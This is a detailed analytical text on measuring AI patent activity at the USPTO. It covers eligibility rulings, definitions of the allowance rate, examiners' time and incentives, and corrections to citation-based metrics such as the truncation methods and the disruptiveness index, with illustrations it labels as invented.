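A change in eligibility rules also affects how many applications companies file, and this effect can last longer than the change in rejections. Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, analysed 4.48 million office actions and applicants' responses from 2012 to 2016, using mechanical manufacturing for comparison. After *Alice*, companies filed fewer applications in all three fields studied: software, business methods and bioinformatics. The reduction was largest in bioinformatics, the use of computing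 on biological data.

Some of those inventions probably became trade secrets or went unprotected. Whalen and Zingg cite a study by Chien and colleagues that also found that software applicants filed fewer applications and reworded their claims.

Applicants learned to write claims that fit the eligibility test. In narrowly defined bioinformatics, eligibility rejections made up 31% of final decisions before *Alice*. After the ruling, they made up 75% of final decisions on applications filed before it and 68% on those filed after it. Better drafting probably explains part of that seven-point difference, but companies may also have stopped filing their weakest claims. The average applicant in business methods also received fewer eligibility rejections on applications filed after the ruling, although those in finance and e-commerce still struggled.

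Kesan and Wang misread their own regression when they report an 83% increase in the probability of rejection for bioinformatics applications filed before *Alice*. The coefficient of 1.593 means that the odds of an eligibility rejection rose almost fivefold ($e^{1.593} \approx 4.9$), and the change in probability depends on the initial probability. For applications filed after the ruling, the odds rose about 3.9-fold. Kesan and Wang also acknowledge that they couldn't prove that rejections in the different fields followed parallel trends before *Alice*, so their estimates deserve less weight than those of Toole and Pairolero.

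An application's wording has a small effect on examiners' decisions. Toole and Pairolero scored how abstract the language of each application was. In the affected classes, *Alice* raised the chance of a rejection by a further 1.7 percentage points for an application whose language was one standard deviation more abstract. Google told the USPTO in 2017 that its applications did better when they clearly explained a technical solution to a technical problem.

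A change in eligibility rules can distort text-based counts of AI patents. After *Desjardins*, applicants have a reason to explain how an invention improves the model itself. An application that once mentioned machine learning in passing may now describe it at length, so a keyword search or a trained classifier would find more AI patents even if companies invented no more than before. Comparing the text-based count with one based on classification codes should reveal some of this distortion, although examiners who read the longer descriptions may also assign more AI codes.

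The effect of *Desjardins* on published filings will also take time to appear. If the decision persuaded a company to file on an invention it would otherwise have kept secret, the office would publish that application in late March 2027 at the earliest, unless the company asked for early publication. Apart from any such early publications, the decision therefore can't explain a rise in published AI applications during 2026. It can affect grants sooner because they come from applications already in the queue.

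### Eligibility in Europe and China

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods, business methods and computer programs as such, but a claim with technical features can still qualify. Running the method on a computer is usually enough to pass this test. When European examiners then judge whether the invention is obvious, they ignore features that make no technical contribution. A claim like Recentive's would probably pass the eligibility test but fail for obviousness, so European figures would record it under obviousness rather than eligibility.

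According to Kesan and Wang, China, Japan and South Korea also look for technical characteristics, and their rules are similar to Europe's with slight differences. An AI claim generally needs to apply its algorithm to a technical problem, and a mathematical method alone is not eligible. A forecaster therefore can't treat eligibility rejection rates from different offices as equivalent.

American rulings and guidance don't bind foreign examiners, so European decisions can help show whether a break in the American figures comes from a change in American rules. If American grants for a set of AI patent families rise after a change in guidance while European grants for the same families don't, the new guidance is a more likely cause than better inventions. The comparison works only if all the families date from before the change, because some commentators advised inventors after *Alice* to seek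 AI patents in Europe and China instead, and such a shift would also change the European figures.

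## Calculate an allowance rate that can be compared over time

Published estimates of the share of applications that the USPTO allows range from 40% to 92%, largely because analysts sort applications by different dates and disagree about whether a refiled application is a new one. Forecasters need to settle on one definition before they can tell whether the rate for AI has risen. They also need to account for changes in examiners' hours, workload and budget, which affect the rate under any definition.

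### Three ways to date an application

In early 2026 Crouch calculated three versions of the allowance rate for published applications. All of them leave out pending applications, and they differ only in the date they use:

- The filing-cohort rate groups applications by the month in which applicants filed them and follows each group to its end.
- The disposal rate groups them by the month in which the patent issued or the office recorded the abandonment.
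- The examiner-action rate groups them by the month in which the office mailed its last substantive decision. That is the notice of allowance for a patent, or the last rejection for an abandoned application.

An applicant has three months to pay the issue fee after an allowance but up to six months to answer a final rejection. Abandonments therefore reach the records later than patents, even when examiners issued the allowance and the final rejection on the same day.

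Suppose examiners allow 60% of applications until mid-2024 and 80% after that. The table follows three invented batches of 50 applications.

| Filed | Examiner's last action | Patents | Abandonments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | October 2023 | 30, in January 2024 | 20, in May 2024 |
| 2021 | March 2024 | 30, in June 2024 | 20, in October 2024 |
| 2022 | October 2024 | 40, in January 2025 | 10, in May 2025 |

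The same 150 applications give these rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filing cohort of 2021 | (30 + 30) / 100 | 60% |
| Filing cohort of 2022 | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Disposals in 2024 | (30 + 30) / 100 | 60% |
| Examiner actions in 2024 | (30 + 40) / 100 | 70% |

The examiner-action rate rises in 2024, the year examiners changed. The disposal rate doesn't move until 2025. The filing-cohort rate jumps between 2021 and 2022, although nothing had changed at the office, and a forecaster might easily connect that jump with the release of ChatGPT.

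The disposal rate also rises temporarily when the office works faster. If examiners go from finishing 100 applications a month to 125 and still allow 70%, the extra patents appear after about three months and the extra abandonments after about seven. For the four months in between, the office records 87.5 patents and 30 abandonments a month, a disposal rate of 74%. The examiner-action rate stays at 70% throughout.

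Crouch, in *The Third Way*, therefore prefers the examiner-action rate for studying office policy. It is also the right rate for s in the accounting identity, which depends on the date of the decision. But nobody knows whether a rejection was the last one until the application has ended, so the rate is too high for the newest months. That is probably why Crouch's chart, published in March 2026, stops at June 2025.

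### Allowance rates from 2001 to 2026

The longest of the three series is the filing-cohort rate in Crouch (2026), *The 20-Year Allowance Rate Arc*. About 71% of the resolved applications from 2001 became patents. The rate fell to 59% for applications filed in May 2006, then climbed to 67% for 2010, 74% for 2015 and 82% for early 2020. Examiners decided these applications years after filing, so they were probably strictest around 2008 to 2010.

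Fewer than 10% of the applications in any group filed before late 2021 are still pending, but even that share can affect the final rate. If 10% of a group is pending and 82% of the rest became patents, the final rate could be anywhere from 74% to 84%. Crouch expects the preliminary figures for later groups to fall, presumably because applications that run into trouble take longest to finish.

Crouch's disposal rate for early 2026, about 75%, and the 82% for early 2020 filings come from different series, so the seven-point difference does not measure a fall in the allowance rate. Examiners may well have become stricter, but measuring by how much requires two points from the same series.

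Dividing a year's patents by the same year's applications, as some commentators do, gives a ratio that drops whenever filings surge, even if examiners are no stricter, because most of the patents come from earlier years' applications. GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025) gives about 365,000 patents and 527,000 new applications for fiscal year 2024, which makes this ratio 69%.

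### How refiling changes the denominator

Applicants who fail can try again with a continuation, and analysts disagree about how to count the second attempt. *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, by Carley, Hegde and Marco, counts only the first. It follows 2.15 million original applications filed from 1996 to 2005 and finds that 55.8% became patents without a continuation. By this measure, the rate fell from 70% for 1996 filings to 40% for 2005 filings, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds That Getting a Patent is Becoming More Difficult*. Carley, Hegde and Marco tracked the applications until mid-2013, when only 0.2% were still pending, so pending cases hardly affect the results.

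Allowance rates are much higher when a patent on a later, related application counts as a success. Written Description (2015), a patent law blog, reports from the same study that the rate rises from 66.6% to over 80% for electrical inventions and from 42.8% to 60% for drugs. The rate for computers and communications, the group that includes software, is 69% by this measure.

Crouch's allowance rate for May 2006 is 59%, while Carley, Hegde and Marco's for 2005 is 40%, although the two groups of applications are only months apart. Most of the gap probably comes from how they treat continuations. Crouch counts each continuation as a separate application. Carley, Hegde and Marco leave continuations out, and count the original application as a failure if the applicant dropped it in favour of a continuation.

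At the other extreme, Cotropia, Quillen and Webster (2015), in *Patent Applications and the Performance of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, put the American rate at about 92% for 1996 to 2013, against 49% in Europe and 53% in Japan. They corrected for refiled applications, R, roughly like this:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{G}{G + A - R}$$

The allowance rate is the number of patents divided by the sum of patents and abandonments. The corrected rate first subtracts refilings from abandonments. In 2014 the patent office recorded 287,526 abandonments and 260,265 refilings. With a round figure of 300,000 patents, the rate is 51% before the correction and 92% after it.

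The correction goes too far as a measure of how examiners decide. If an applicant fails four times and succeeds with the fourth refiling, the formula gives 1/(1 + 4 − 4), or 100%, and ignores the four failures. Applicants also file continuations after an allowance, as the Ohio company did, and those have no abandonment to cancel. The Written Description post recounts its author's conference claim, based on the 2014 figures, that only about 9% of applications end in abandonment. One of the researchers behind the 55.8% estimate got in touch to correct this, and the post puts the true figure in the 30% range.

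Requests for continued examination cause a different problem, because the USPTO's records treat them as abandonments. Take 100 applications, of which 75 eventually become patents and 25 fail for good, with 25 such requests along the way:

$$\frac{75}{75+25} = 75\% \qquad\qquad \frac{75}{75+25+25} = 60\%$$

If the requests rise to 40 and every application has the same outcome as before, the second figure drops to 54%. Patently-O's *Patent Application Outcomes Rising Allowances and Falling Abandonments* (2012) leaves these requests out of its calculation, which is safer.

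Law360 reported a surge in requests for continued examination, which the shrinking backlog only partly explains. Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO* points out that in December 2024 the office ended a programme that let applicants have a final rejection reconsidered without paying for continued examination. Since October 2025 examiners have also received less credit for interviews with applicants, which are another way to settle a dispute early. A rate that counts requests for continued examination as abandonments could therefore fall in 2026 even if just as many applications succeed.

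The surge can also temporarily raise a correctly calculated rate. Applications in continued examination are still pending, so the calculation excludes them but counts the ones that examiners allowed without trouble.

### Examiners' hours

American law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must allow it unless they can explain why they are rejecting it. Finding reasons to reject an application takes time, and showing obviousness takes the most because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. An examiner spends only about nineteen hours on the average application, spread over several years.

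In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used promotions to measure what happens when examiners have less time per application. Each step up the federal pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10% to 15%. They tracked about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications that ended between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical unit, so promoted examiners don't get easier cases.

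| Pay grade | Hours for an AI application | Grant rate, all fields, compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 points |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.1 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 points |

The 19 points are the upper estimate, and other specifications, including one that allows separately for years of experience, give 9 to 14 points. Experience alone is an unlikely explanation, because the grant rate jumps at the promotion to GS-14 and then falls by about two points over the next five years. The last two promotions also let examiners sign decisions without a superior's review, which could by itself raise the grant rate, but the rate rises at the earlier promotions too.

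After promotion, examiners searched less and made fewer obviousness rejections. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents generally cited them less. The extra patents therefore probably covered weaker inventions.

If halving the hours adds 9 to 19 points, a 10% cut adds about 1.4 to 2.9 points. This assumes that equal percentage cuts have equal effects, and the data are more than a decade old. Still, the 2019 eligibility guidance probably produced a change of about the same size, and a cut in hours would come with no announcement of new rules.

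### Production targets and the backlog campaign

In six focus groups for GAO's 2025 report, nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners described pressure to produce and said they put the number of applications they review ahead of the quality of the review. Patent Progress, an advocacy site, reports in *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025) that examiners receive bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality.

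The office's quality figures do little to guard against this. In fiscal year 2023, its reviewers found that 92% to 98% of patents met each of the four legal requirements, taken separately, but only 84% met all four. At that rate, about 58,000 of the 365,000 patents granted the next year would have failed at least one. The USPTO announced in April 2026 that it was beating all its quality targets, but it was probably measuring each requirement separately, since GAO had found no target for all four together.

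The same USPTO announcement put the unexamined inventory at 776,995 on April 6, 2026, about 7% below its peak of January 2025. By August it was about 756,000. According to GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, the office reduced the inventory by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and expanding AI search tools. It aims to bring the inventory below 599,000, which GAO thinks is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

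First responses have become faster, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11% between January 2025 and August 2026. The increase may come partly from clearing old applications and partly from extra rounds of continued examination. Forecasters who expect the shrinking inventory to raise grants quickly should allow for this delay.

Attrition lowers the allowance rate. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. For the 8,944 examiners employed at the end of fiscal year 2024, those rates mean about 680 departures a year instead of 260. Their replacements start at lower grades, where examiners have more time per application and lower grant rates. If a tenth of all applications moved from GS-14 to GS-7 examiners, Frakes and Wasserman's estimates imply that the allowance rate would fall by 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points, enough to cancel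 most of the increase from a 10% cut in hours. We don't know which effect is currently larger.

AI may soon change the time examiners have for each application more than any quota does. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) quotes the acting patents commissioner, Barry Schindler, as saying that agents could shorten the review process to one year. If the office lets examiners keep the time they save, they should find more earlier documents and reject more applications, so better AI could lower the allowance rate for AI patents. If the office raises their quotas instead, the rate may not change much.

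### Office funding and extra reviews

Fees provide all of the USPTO's funding, and the office collects issue and maintenance fees only on patents it grants. Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, argue that this gives the office a financial reason to allow more applications. Funding shortages also reduce the number of examiners. When fee income fell in 2009, the office froze hiring, and by May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine, according to Kappos, then its director.

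Refiling adds to the office's incentive to allow applications, because it can never finally reject an applicant who keeps refiling, while an allowance ends the matter. Frakes and Wasserman tested this in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* by comparing technologies where repeat applications are common with technologies where they are rare. According to a passage of theirs quoted in Techdirt's *Shocked, Shocked To Learn The Patent Office Is Structurally Designed To Approve*, grant rates rose more in the technologies with many repeat applications when the backlog grew and money ran short in the mid-1990s.

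These include computing. A common correction subtracts the change in a mechanical control class from the change in AI, but this removes only part of a backlog's effect because the patent office responds to backlogs more strongly in computing. Medical technology is a better control because it also has many repeat applications, and the abstract-idea rules affect it less than they affect software.

Some administrative changes affect the allowance rate in only one field. From about 2005, a second examiner had to confirm every allowance of a business-method patent, and IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) reports that the allowance rate dropped significantly. In one examining unit it was about 4%. The second review began before the 2008 *Bilski* ruling tightened the legal test, so an analyst who looked only at court decisions would date the fall too late.

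### Building the comparable series

An analyst can remove most of these distortions with the USPTO's application records:

1. Select AI applications with one snapshot of the classification codes, and start from original applications only.
2. When an applicant abandoned an original in favour of a continuation, follow the continuation and record one outcome for the whole chain.
3. Treat a request for continued examination as a pending application.
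4. Date each outcome by the examiner's last action, and drop at least the last nine months.
5. Hold the mix of examiners and technical fields constant.

The last step uses fixed weights. If $s_{j,t}$ is the allowance rate of group j in year t, and $w_j$ is that group's share of applications in a base year, the adjusted rate is:

$$s^*_t = \sum_j w_j\, s_{j,t}$$

Suppose that senior examiners allow 76% of AI applications and junior examiners allow 62%. If the juniors' share of applications doubles from 20% to 40%, the ordinary rate falls from 73.2% to 70.4%, even though neither group's rate has changed. The adjusted rate stays at 73.2% because it holds the juniors' share at 20%. Frakes and Wasserman needed freedom-of-information requests to learn examiners' pay grades. Application records name the examiner, so an analyst without pay grades can still follow the same examiners over time.

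### Reading a rise in the AI units

Even an allowance rate that can be compared over time is a poor sign of AI progress. Examiners compare each claim with everything already public, including research papers, so the standard rises as the field advances. If researchers produce twice as many inventions, each as far ahead of earlier work as before, applications double but the allowance rate stays the same.

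The rate can even be highest when a field is young. The Written Description post suggests that the office granted too many software patents in the 1990s because little earlier work was on record and what existed was hard to search. The rate for a new AI technique could likewise fall as the literature grows, while the technique improves.

The allowance rate has also changed little compared with the growth of AI patenting. Its largest rise in two decades, from 59% to 82% in Crouch's cohorts, added only about 2.4% a year to grants over nearly fourteen years, while the AI Index's count grew 29% a year.

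A rise in the AI units could have at least four causes, and each leaves a different trace:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Better inventions | The European office also grants more of the same patent families, with claims as broad as before |
| Narrower claims | The independent claims in granted patents get longer, or applicants add more words to them before the grant |
| Looser rules | Eligibility rejections fall from the date of a change, even on applications filed before it, while obviousness rejections don't |
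| Faster office | The same examiners allow more as their quotas rise, and the rate also rises in medical technology |

Better inventions and hurried examiners are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because obviousness rejections fall in both cases. The European comparison also helps here, but it can take years for both offices to decide.

Suppose the adjusted rate rises from 70% to 78% in the AI units and by four points in medical technology. Subtracting the medical technology rise leaves four points. If eligibility rejections also fell by ten points, the previous section's formula attributes one to four points to looser rules. That leaves zero to three points for better inventions and narrower claims together. Even if better inventions accounted for all three, they would have produced a one-time increase of about 4% in AI grants.

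## Adjust citation metrics

Filing counts, grant counts and allowance rates give every patent equal weight, although a few inventions matter far more than the rest. Researchers therefore often weight patents by their forward citations. These weights help discount trivial patents, but they also depend on lawyers' habits, examiners' searches and when an analyst downloads the data.

### Citations as a sign of importance

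A patent cites earlier documents that bear on what its owner may claim. If many later patents cite an invention, many inventors presumably built on it or had to work around it.

Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested this idea on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The test used a weighted count that gives each patent one point for itself and one for every citation C it receives:

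$$\text{weighted count}_t = \sum_i (1 + C_i)$$

The weighted count closely tracked independent estimates of the social value of better scanners. The plain count followed research spending instead. That study covered one technology, but Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, found a similar pattern in over 4,800 American manufacturers across thirty years. Companies' stock-market value correlated better with citation-weighted patent counts than with plain patent counts, mainly because investors put a high value on companies that owned very highly cited patents.

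Later studies are less encouraging. Abrams and Sampat found that citations to drug patents are only weakly related to the drugs' private or social value. Abrams, Akcigit and Popadak reported in 2018 that citations rise with a patent's value only up to a point and then fall, so the most valuable patents receive fewer citations than those of middling value. Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2020), in *Patent citations reexamined*, suggest from that result that very high counts may reflect strategic use of the patent system. The 2018 result fits poorly with the older finding about very highly cited patents, and changes in how companies cite could explain part of the difference. No one seems to have run a test like Trajtenberg's on AI patents.

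### Two corrections for truncation

Citations take years to appear. The applicant and the examiner each list documents, and the USPTO prints the citations on the front page when the patent issues, as IPWatchdog's *The Value of Hidden Citations in Patent Evaluation* (2017) explains. A pending application therefore adds nothing to the count. In the 2006 edition of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) patent database, the standard one for research, Lerner and Seru found that patents filed from 1992 on had about a third as many citations as those filed from 1975 to 1991.

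Researchers mostly correct for this with methods that Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg developed around 2001. The lag-distribution method uses old patents to learn what share of their lifetime citations patents usually have at each age. It then divides a young patent's citations by that share. This invented example looks at AI patents from the end of 2026:

| Grant year | Citations per patent so far | Usual share received by that age | Estimated lifetime citations |
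|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8.0 | 80% | 10.0 |
| 2021 | 4.4 | 40% | 11.0 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 12% | 12.5 |

The raw figures fall by four-fifths, while the corrected ones rise by a quarter. But the estimate for 2024 depends heavily on the assumption that patents have 12% of their total citations after two years. If AI patents now collect citations faster than older patents did and already have 18% by then, the estimate is 8.3 and the corrected figures fall instead of rising. Lerner and Seru found that citations to computer and electronics patents do arrive early. The method is even cruder for a single patent, because one extra citation adds more than eight to the estimate and a patent with none stays at zero.

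The fixed-effect method divides each patent's citations by the average for patents from the same field and year:

| Patent | Citations | Average for its field and year | Relative citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent, 2016 | 12 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| AI patent, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Pump patent, 2024 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

Dividing by the group average needs no assumption about how quickly citations arrive, so it suits an analyst who wants to pick out the leading AI patents of a given year. The result is unstable when averages are low, and here the pump patent comes first with a single citation. The method also can't show whether AI patents as a whole are becoming more important, because it sets every group's average to 1. If a breakthrough raises citations throughout a field, the division removes the increase.

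Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg also proposed a fuller model, which Lerner and Seru call quasi-structural. In simplified form, the citations that patents of field k and year s receive in year t are, on average:

$$c_{k,s,t} = \alpha_k \times \alpha_s \times \alpha_t \times f_k(t-s)$$

The function f describes how citations rise and fade with age. The term for the citing year, $\alpha_t$, accounts for any general lengthening of citation lists, so $\alpha_s$ measures the importance of patents from year s. Because age is $t - s$, separating all three effects requires an assumption. The usual one, that f keeps its shape over time, is doubtful for AI.

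### How the corrections performed

Dass, Nanda and Xiao (2017), in *Truncation bias corrections in patent data*, checked these methods using an update that extended the NBER database from 2006 to 2010. The corrections had performed poorly for the last years of the 2006 edition, and several published findings that relied on those years no longer held in the new data.

Lerner and Seru compared the 2006 edition with records up to 2012 for 1,807 listed companies. All of the corrections helped, but a large error remained, mostly in computers and electronics. For some technologies the correction overshot and estimated more patents than the office eventually granted. The error in citations was largest for patents filed in 1998, eight years before the data ended, so dropping the last two or three years is not enough. (It would probably have looked larger for later years if the comparison data had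 run past 2012.)

The remaining error was larger for big companies and for those that spent more of their revenue on research, even after Lerner and Seru allowed for year, industry and company. An analyst who asks whether large, research-heavy companies produce more important AI patents would therefore get a partly spurious answer.

One of Lerner and Seru's examples concerns state laws that protect companies from takeovers. Citations per patent seemed to fall after states adopted these laws. When Lerner and Seru left out companies from California and Massachusetts, the effect shrank to about a sixth of its original size. California had never adopted such a law, and its computer and electronics companies were in the middle of a citation boom, which made the other states look worse by comparison.

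Their checklist for avoiding such mistakes comes down to these steps:

1. Find out whether the mix of technologies, regions and companies changed during the period.
2. Repeat the analysis separately for different periods, technologies and regions.
3. Compare two editions of the same database, and check whether the difference between them is related to whatever the study is about.
4. Take most care when much of the activity falls within ten years of the end of the data.
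5. Look for other faults in the records, such as patents that companies assign to subsidiaries or shell companies.

Most AI patents fall within the ten years of step 4 because the yearly number of grants has grown fast. A forecaster can use step 3 to measure the problem directly. Suppose a forecaster using only data up to 2020 estimates 10 lifetime citations for AI patents from 2017, and these patents already have 12 by the end of 2026. The estimate made when the patents were three years old was at least 17% too low, so the forecaster should expect errors of at least that size for patents from 2023, which are three years old in 2026.

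### Who adds the citations

American patents have marked examiners' citations separately since 2001. *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows* (Alcácer and Gittelman, 2006) found that examiners add two-thirds of the citations on the average patent and all of them on 40% of patents. Inventors may never have heard of the work an examiner cites, so these citations are poor evidence that one invention led to another.

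The share of citations that examiners add depends on who is applying. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, studied every patent granted from 2001 to 2003 and found that differences between companies explained most of the variation in this share. It was highest for foreign applicants, and also high for companies that file a lot and in electronics, communications and computing. AI patents often fall into all three groups.

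Examiners can supply two-thirds of the citations on the average patent but a much smaller share of all citations. Suppose one patent lists 5 documents, all found by the examiner, and another lists 200, of which the examiner found 5. The examiners' average share is 51%, but they supplied only 5% of the documents. Raw citation totals therefore mostly reflect the choices of the applicants with the longest lists.

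Examiners' citations are still useful as evidence of technical closeness, because examiners look for documents that could block a claim. *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2010) found that when examiners reject claims, they rely almost entirely on documents they found themselves. But studies that Lerner and Seru cite found that examiners tend to cite patents that they examined themselves or that describe a field especially well. It is best to compute a metric separately from examiners' citations and from applicants' citations. If AI patents gain on other fields in both versions, lawyers' habits are an unlikely explanation.

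### Long lists and the duty to disclose

Kuhn and colleagues found that the patents citing more than 100 references each, fewer than 5% of all patents, make 46.8% of all citations. An earlier draft of their paper classed reference lists by how hard they are for an examiner to read: "routine" (up to 20 references), "difficult" (21 to 100), "extreme" (101 to 250) and "impossible" (more than 250). According to Patently-O (2017), patents in the "impossible" group made half of all applicant citations in patents issued in the first eight months of 2017.

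Kuhn and colleagues compared the text of citing and cited patents to test whether the extra citations were informative. The average similarity had fallen considerably, and citations from the longest lists were especially uninformative. They then repeated several well-known studies and concluded that general assumptions about citations had misled researchers.

The law explains much of this. Everyone involved in an American application must tell the USPTO about documents they know to be relevant, although they need not search for any. According to *Strategic Citation* (Marco, Younge and Kuhn, 2023), no other country requires this. If a court finds that an applicant deceived the office, it can make the whole patent unenforceable. Applicants therefore risk losing the patent if they leave out a relevant document, whereas adding an irrelevant one used to cost almost nothing. Lerner and Seru describe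 other motives, such as burying an awkward document in a long list or citing a rival's patents to impress a future jury.

Some applicants may also cite too little, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for padding. An earlier study estimated that applicants withhold 21% to 33% of relevant citations, but Marco and colleagues argue that its design does not match how courts identify withholding.

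In May 2011 the Federal Circuit made it less risky for applicants to leave documents out of their citation lists. Its ruling in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* generally requires an accused infringer to prove both that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office and that the office would have refused the claim if it had known of the document. Courts had previously accepted weak proof of one if proof of the other was strong. Lists should have become shorter after the ruling, but the data show no obvious change in the trend. The longest lists still dominated in 2014 and 2017, perhaps because the USPTO kept its own broader disclosure rule and lawyers kept their habits.

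Since January 19, 2025, applicants have also had to pay for long citation lists. The fee is $200 once an applicant has submitted more than 50 documents during an application, and the total rises to $500 above 100 documents and $800 above 200. Documents that the examiner finds don't count. These fees are small next to attorney fees, and there seems to be no estimate of their effect yet, but even a moderate response by applicants would noticeably change citation totals. If the lists on patents with more than 100 citations were half as long, total citations would fall by about 23%.

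Such a fall would look like a decline in the importance of earlier patents. If an analyst compared the first three years of citations to AI patents from 2018 and from 2023, the new fees would affect most of the later window, which runs from 2023 to 2026, and none of the earlier one. Counting only examiners' citations avoids this problem.

Another correction is to give every citing patent one vote and divide it among the documents it cites:

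| Cited patent | Length of each citing patent's list | Raw citations | Weighted citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20 and 400 | 3 | 0.153 |
| B | 300 each, six patents | 6 | 0.020 |

Patent B has twice as many citations as patent A but an eighth of the weight. The method can undervalue B, because a company that expects to defend a valuable patent in court has good reason to cite thoroughly. A simpler method is to ignore citing patents with more than 100 references. A forecaster can trust a ranking more if it holds under both methods.

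### The dispute over disruptive patents

Some researchers combine citations into an index of how disruptive a patent is. The most prominent one, the CD index, starts from the idea that a disruptive invention makes earlier work obsolete, so later patents cite the invention without citing what it built on. It uses three counts of later patents, normally over five years. $N_F$ cite only the invention, $N_B$ cite both the invention and some of its predecessors, and $N_R$ cite only the predecessors:

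$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

The index runs from −1, for an invention that consolidates earlier work, to 1. In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that the average for American patents fell from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. Newspapers around the world treated this as evidence that innovation was slowing.

*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023, revised February 2026) attributes most of the drop in measured disruptiveness to missing data, because Park and colleagues left out citations to patents published before 1976. If one later patent cites only the invention, three cite it together with its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors, the index is (1 − 3)/6, or −0.33. If all the predecessors date from before 1976 and are missing from the data, four patents seem to cite the invention alone, the other two are no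 longer counted, and the index is 1. One patent from 1980 cites 13 documents from 1958 to 1974, all of which Park and colleagues' data omit.

With the older citations restored, the average falls only from 0.09 to 0.05. This decline is 0.04 instead of 0.34, so the missing citations account for 88% of the original decline. Macher and colleagues also moved the cut-off to 1986 and then to 1996, and each time a similarly steep decline appeared just after the new date. This is very strong evidence that the cut-off produces the steep decline.

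The rest of their argument is less conclusive. They call the remaining decline marginal because it covers two percent of the index's possible range, but a fall from 0.09 to 0.05 is a 44% drop. Longer citation lists could explain some of that drop, since they make a later patent more likely to cite a predecessor too.

Macher and colleagues also count citations to published patent applications, which Park and colleagues ignored. Since a change in the law led the USPTO to begin publishing applications, patents often cite an invention's published application instead of its granted patent. With these citations included, average disruptiveness has been roughly stable since 2005, and the number of highly disruptive patents has risen, especially since 2008. Part of that rise may come from growth in the total number of patents.

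The 1976 cut-off matters little for AI, and Macher and colleagues found the smallest bias in information technology. But an analyst who builds an AI dataset with citations starting in 2010 would recreate the same false decline in the years after 2010. The analyst can avoid this by including every cited document, whatever its date or field, and matching published applications to their patents.

### What changes for AI patents

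Rapid growth in AI patents raises the average number of citations each one receives in its early years. Suppose that every new AI patent cites five AI patents from the previous three years. If yearly grants are constant, the average patent receives five citations in its first three years. If grants grow 29% a year, the average is 8.1, because there are more citing patents for each cited one. At 8.2%, the AI Index's growth rate for 2024, it is 5.8. A lasting slowdown from 29% to 8.2% would therefore cut early citations per patent by 28%, even if the inventions were just as important. Average early citations in AI thus partly reflect growth in grants, which the grant count already measures.

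The patent office's speed has a similar effect. When examiners clear a backlog, citing patents issue sooner, so recent AI patents collect early citations faster than older ones did. Because the USPTO began shrinking its backlog in 2025, lag-distribution estimates from 2026 data are likely to be somewhat too high.

Citation counts also distort comparisons between countries. American patents have long citation lists because of the disclosure duty, so an invention whose follow-up patents are mostly American collects more citations than one whose follow-up patents are mostly Chinese. Jaffe and De Rassenfosse, in *Patent Citation Data in Social Science Research*, list differences between offices among the four main pitfalls of citation data. Counting only the citations made by one office's examiners, for both countries' patents, removes most of this distortion.

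AI inventions also often build on research papers, which patent-to-patent citations leave out. Patents list papers on their front pages, but Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat's *In-Text Patent Citations* found that only 24% of those papers also appear in the patent's description. The papers that inventors mention in the description seem to track real flows of knowledge better than those on the front page. They also become visible sooner, because the office publishes the description with the application. For example, a count of new applications that mention the 2017 transformer paper would show how fast companies were building on it, long before any of those applications became patents.

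Papers cite patents too rarely for those citations to help. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (Li and Bu, 2026) found patents in the reference lists of only 746 of 189,073 AI-related articles in a biomedical archive, about 0.4%. Many of those citations only gave background. The search could find only references that publishers had labelled as patents, and computer scientists may cite patents at a different rate, but the rate would have to be many times higher to be useful.

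### Text-based measures

Some researchers compare the wording of patents instead of using citations. One common measure gives a patent a high score if it resembles later patents more than earlier ones. Another counts the new terms or word pairs in a patent that later patents adopt. These measures are hard for lawyers to pad, and they work for patents that nobody cites.

Adjusted citation metrics don't settle the argument about innovation, because the answer depends on what counts as new. Macher and colleagues note that their result differs from a 2022 study by Kalyani, which used new word pairs to identify novel ideas, but agrees with a 2023 study by Braguinsky and colleagues, which found a sharp rise in novel applications after 2005.

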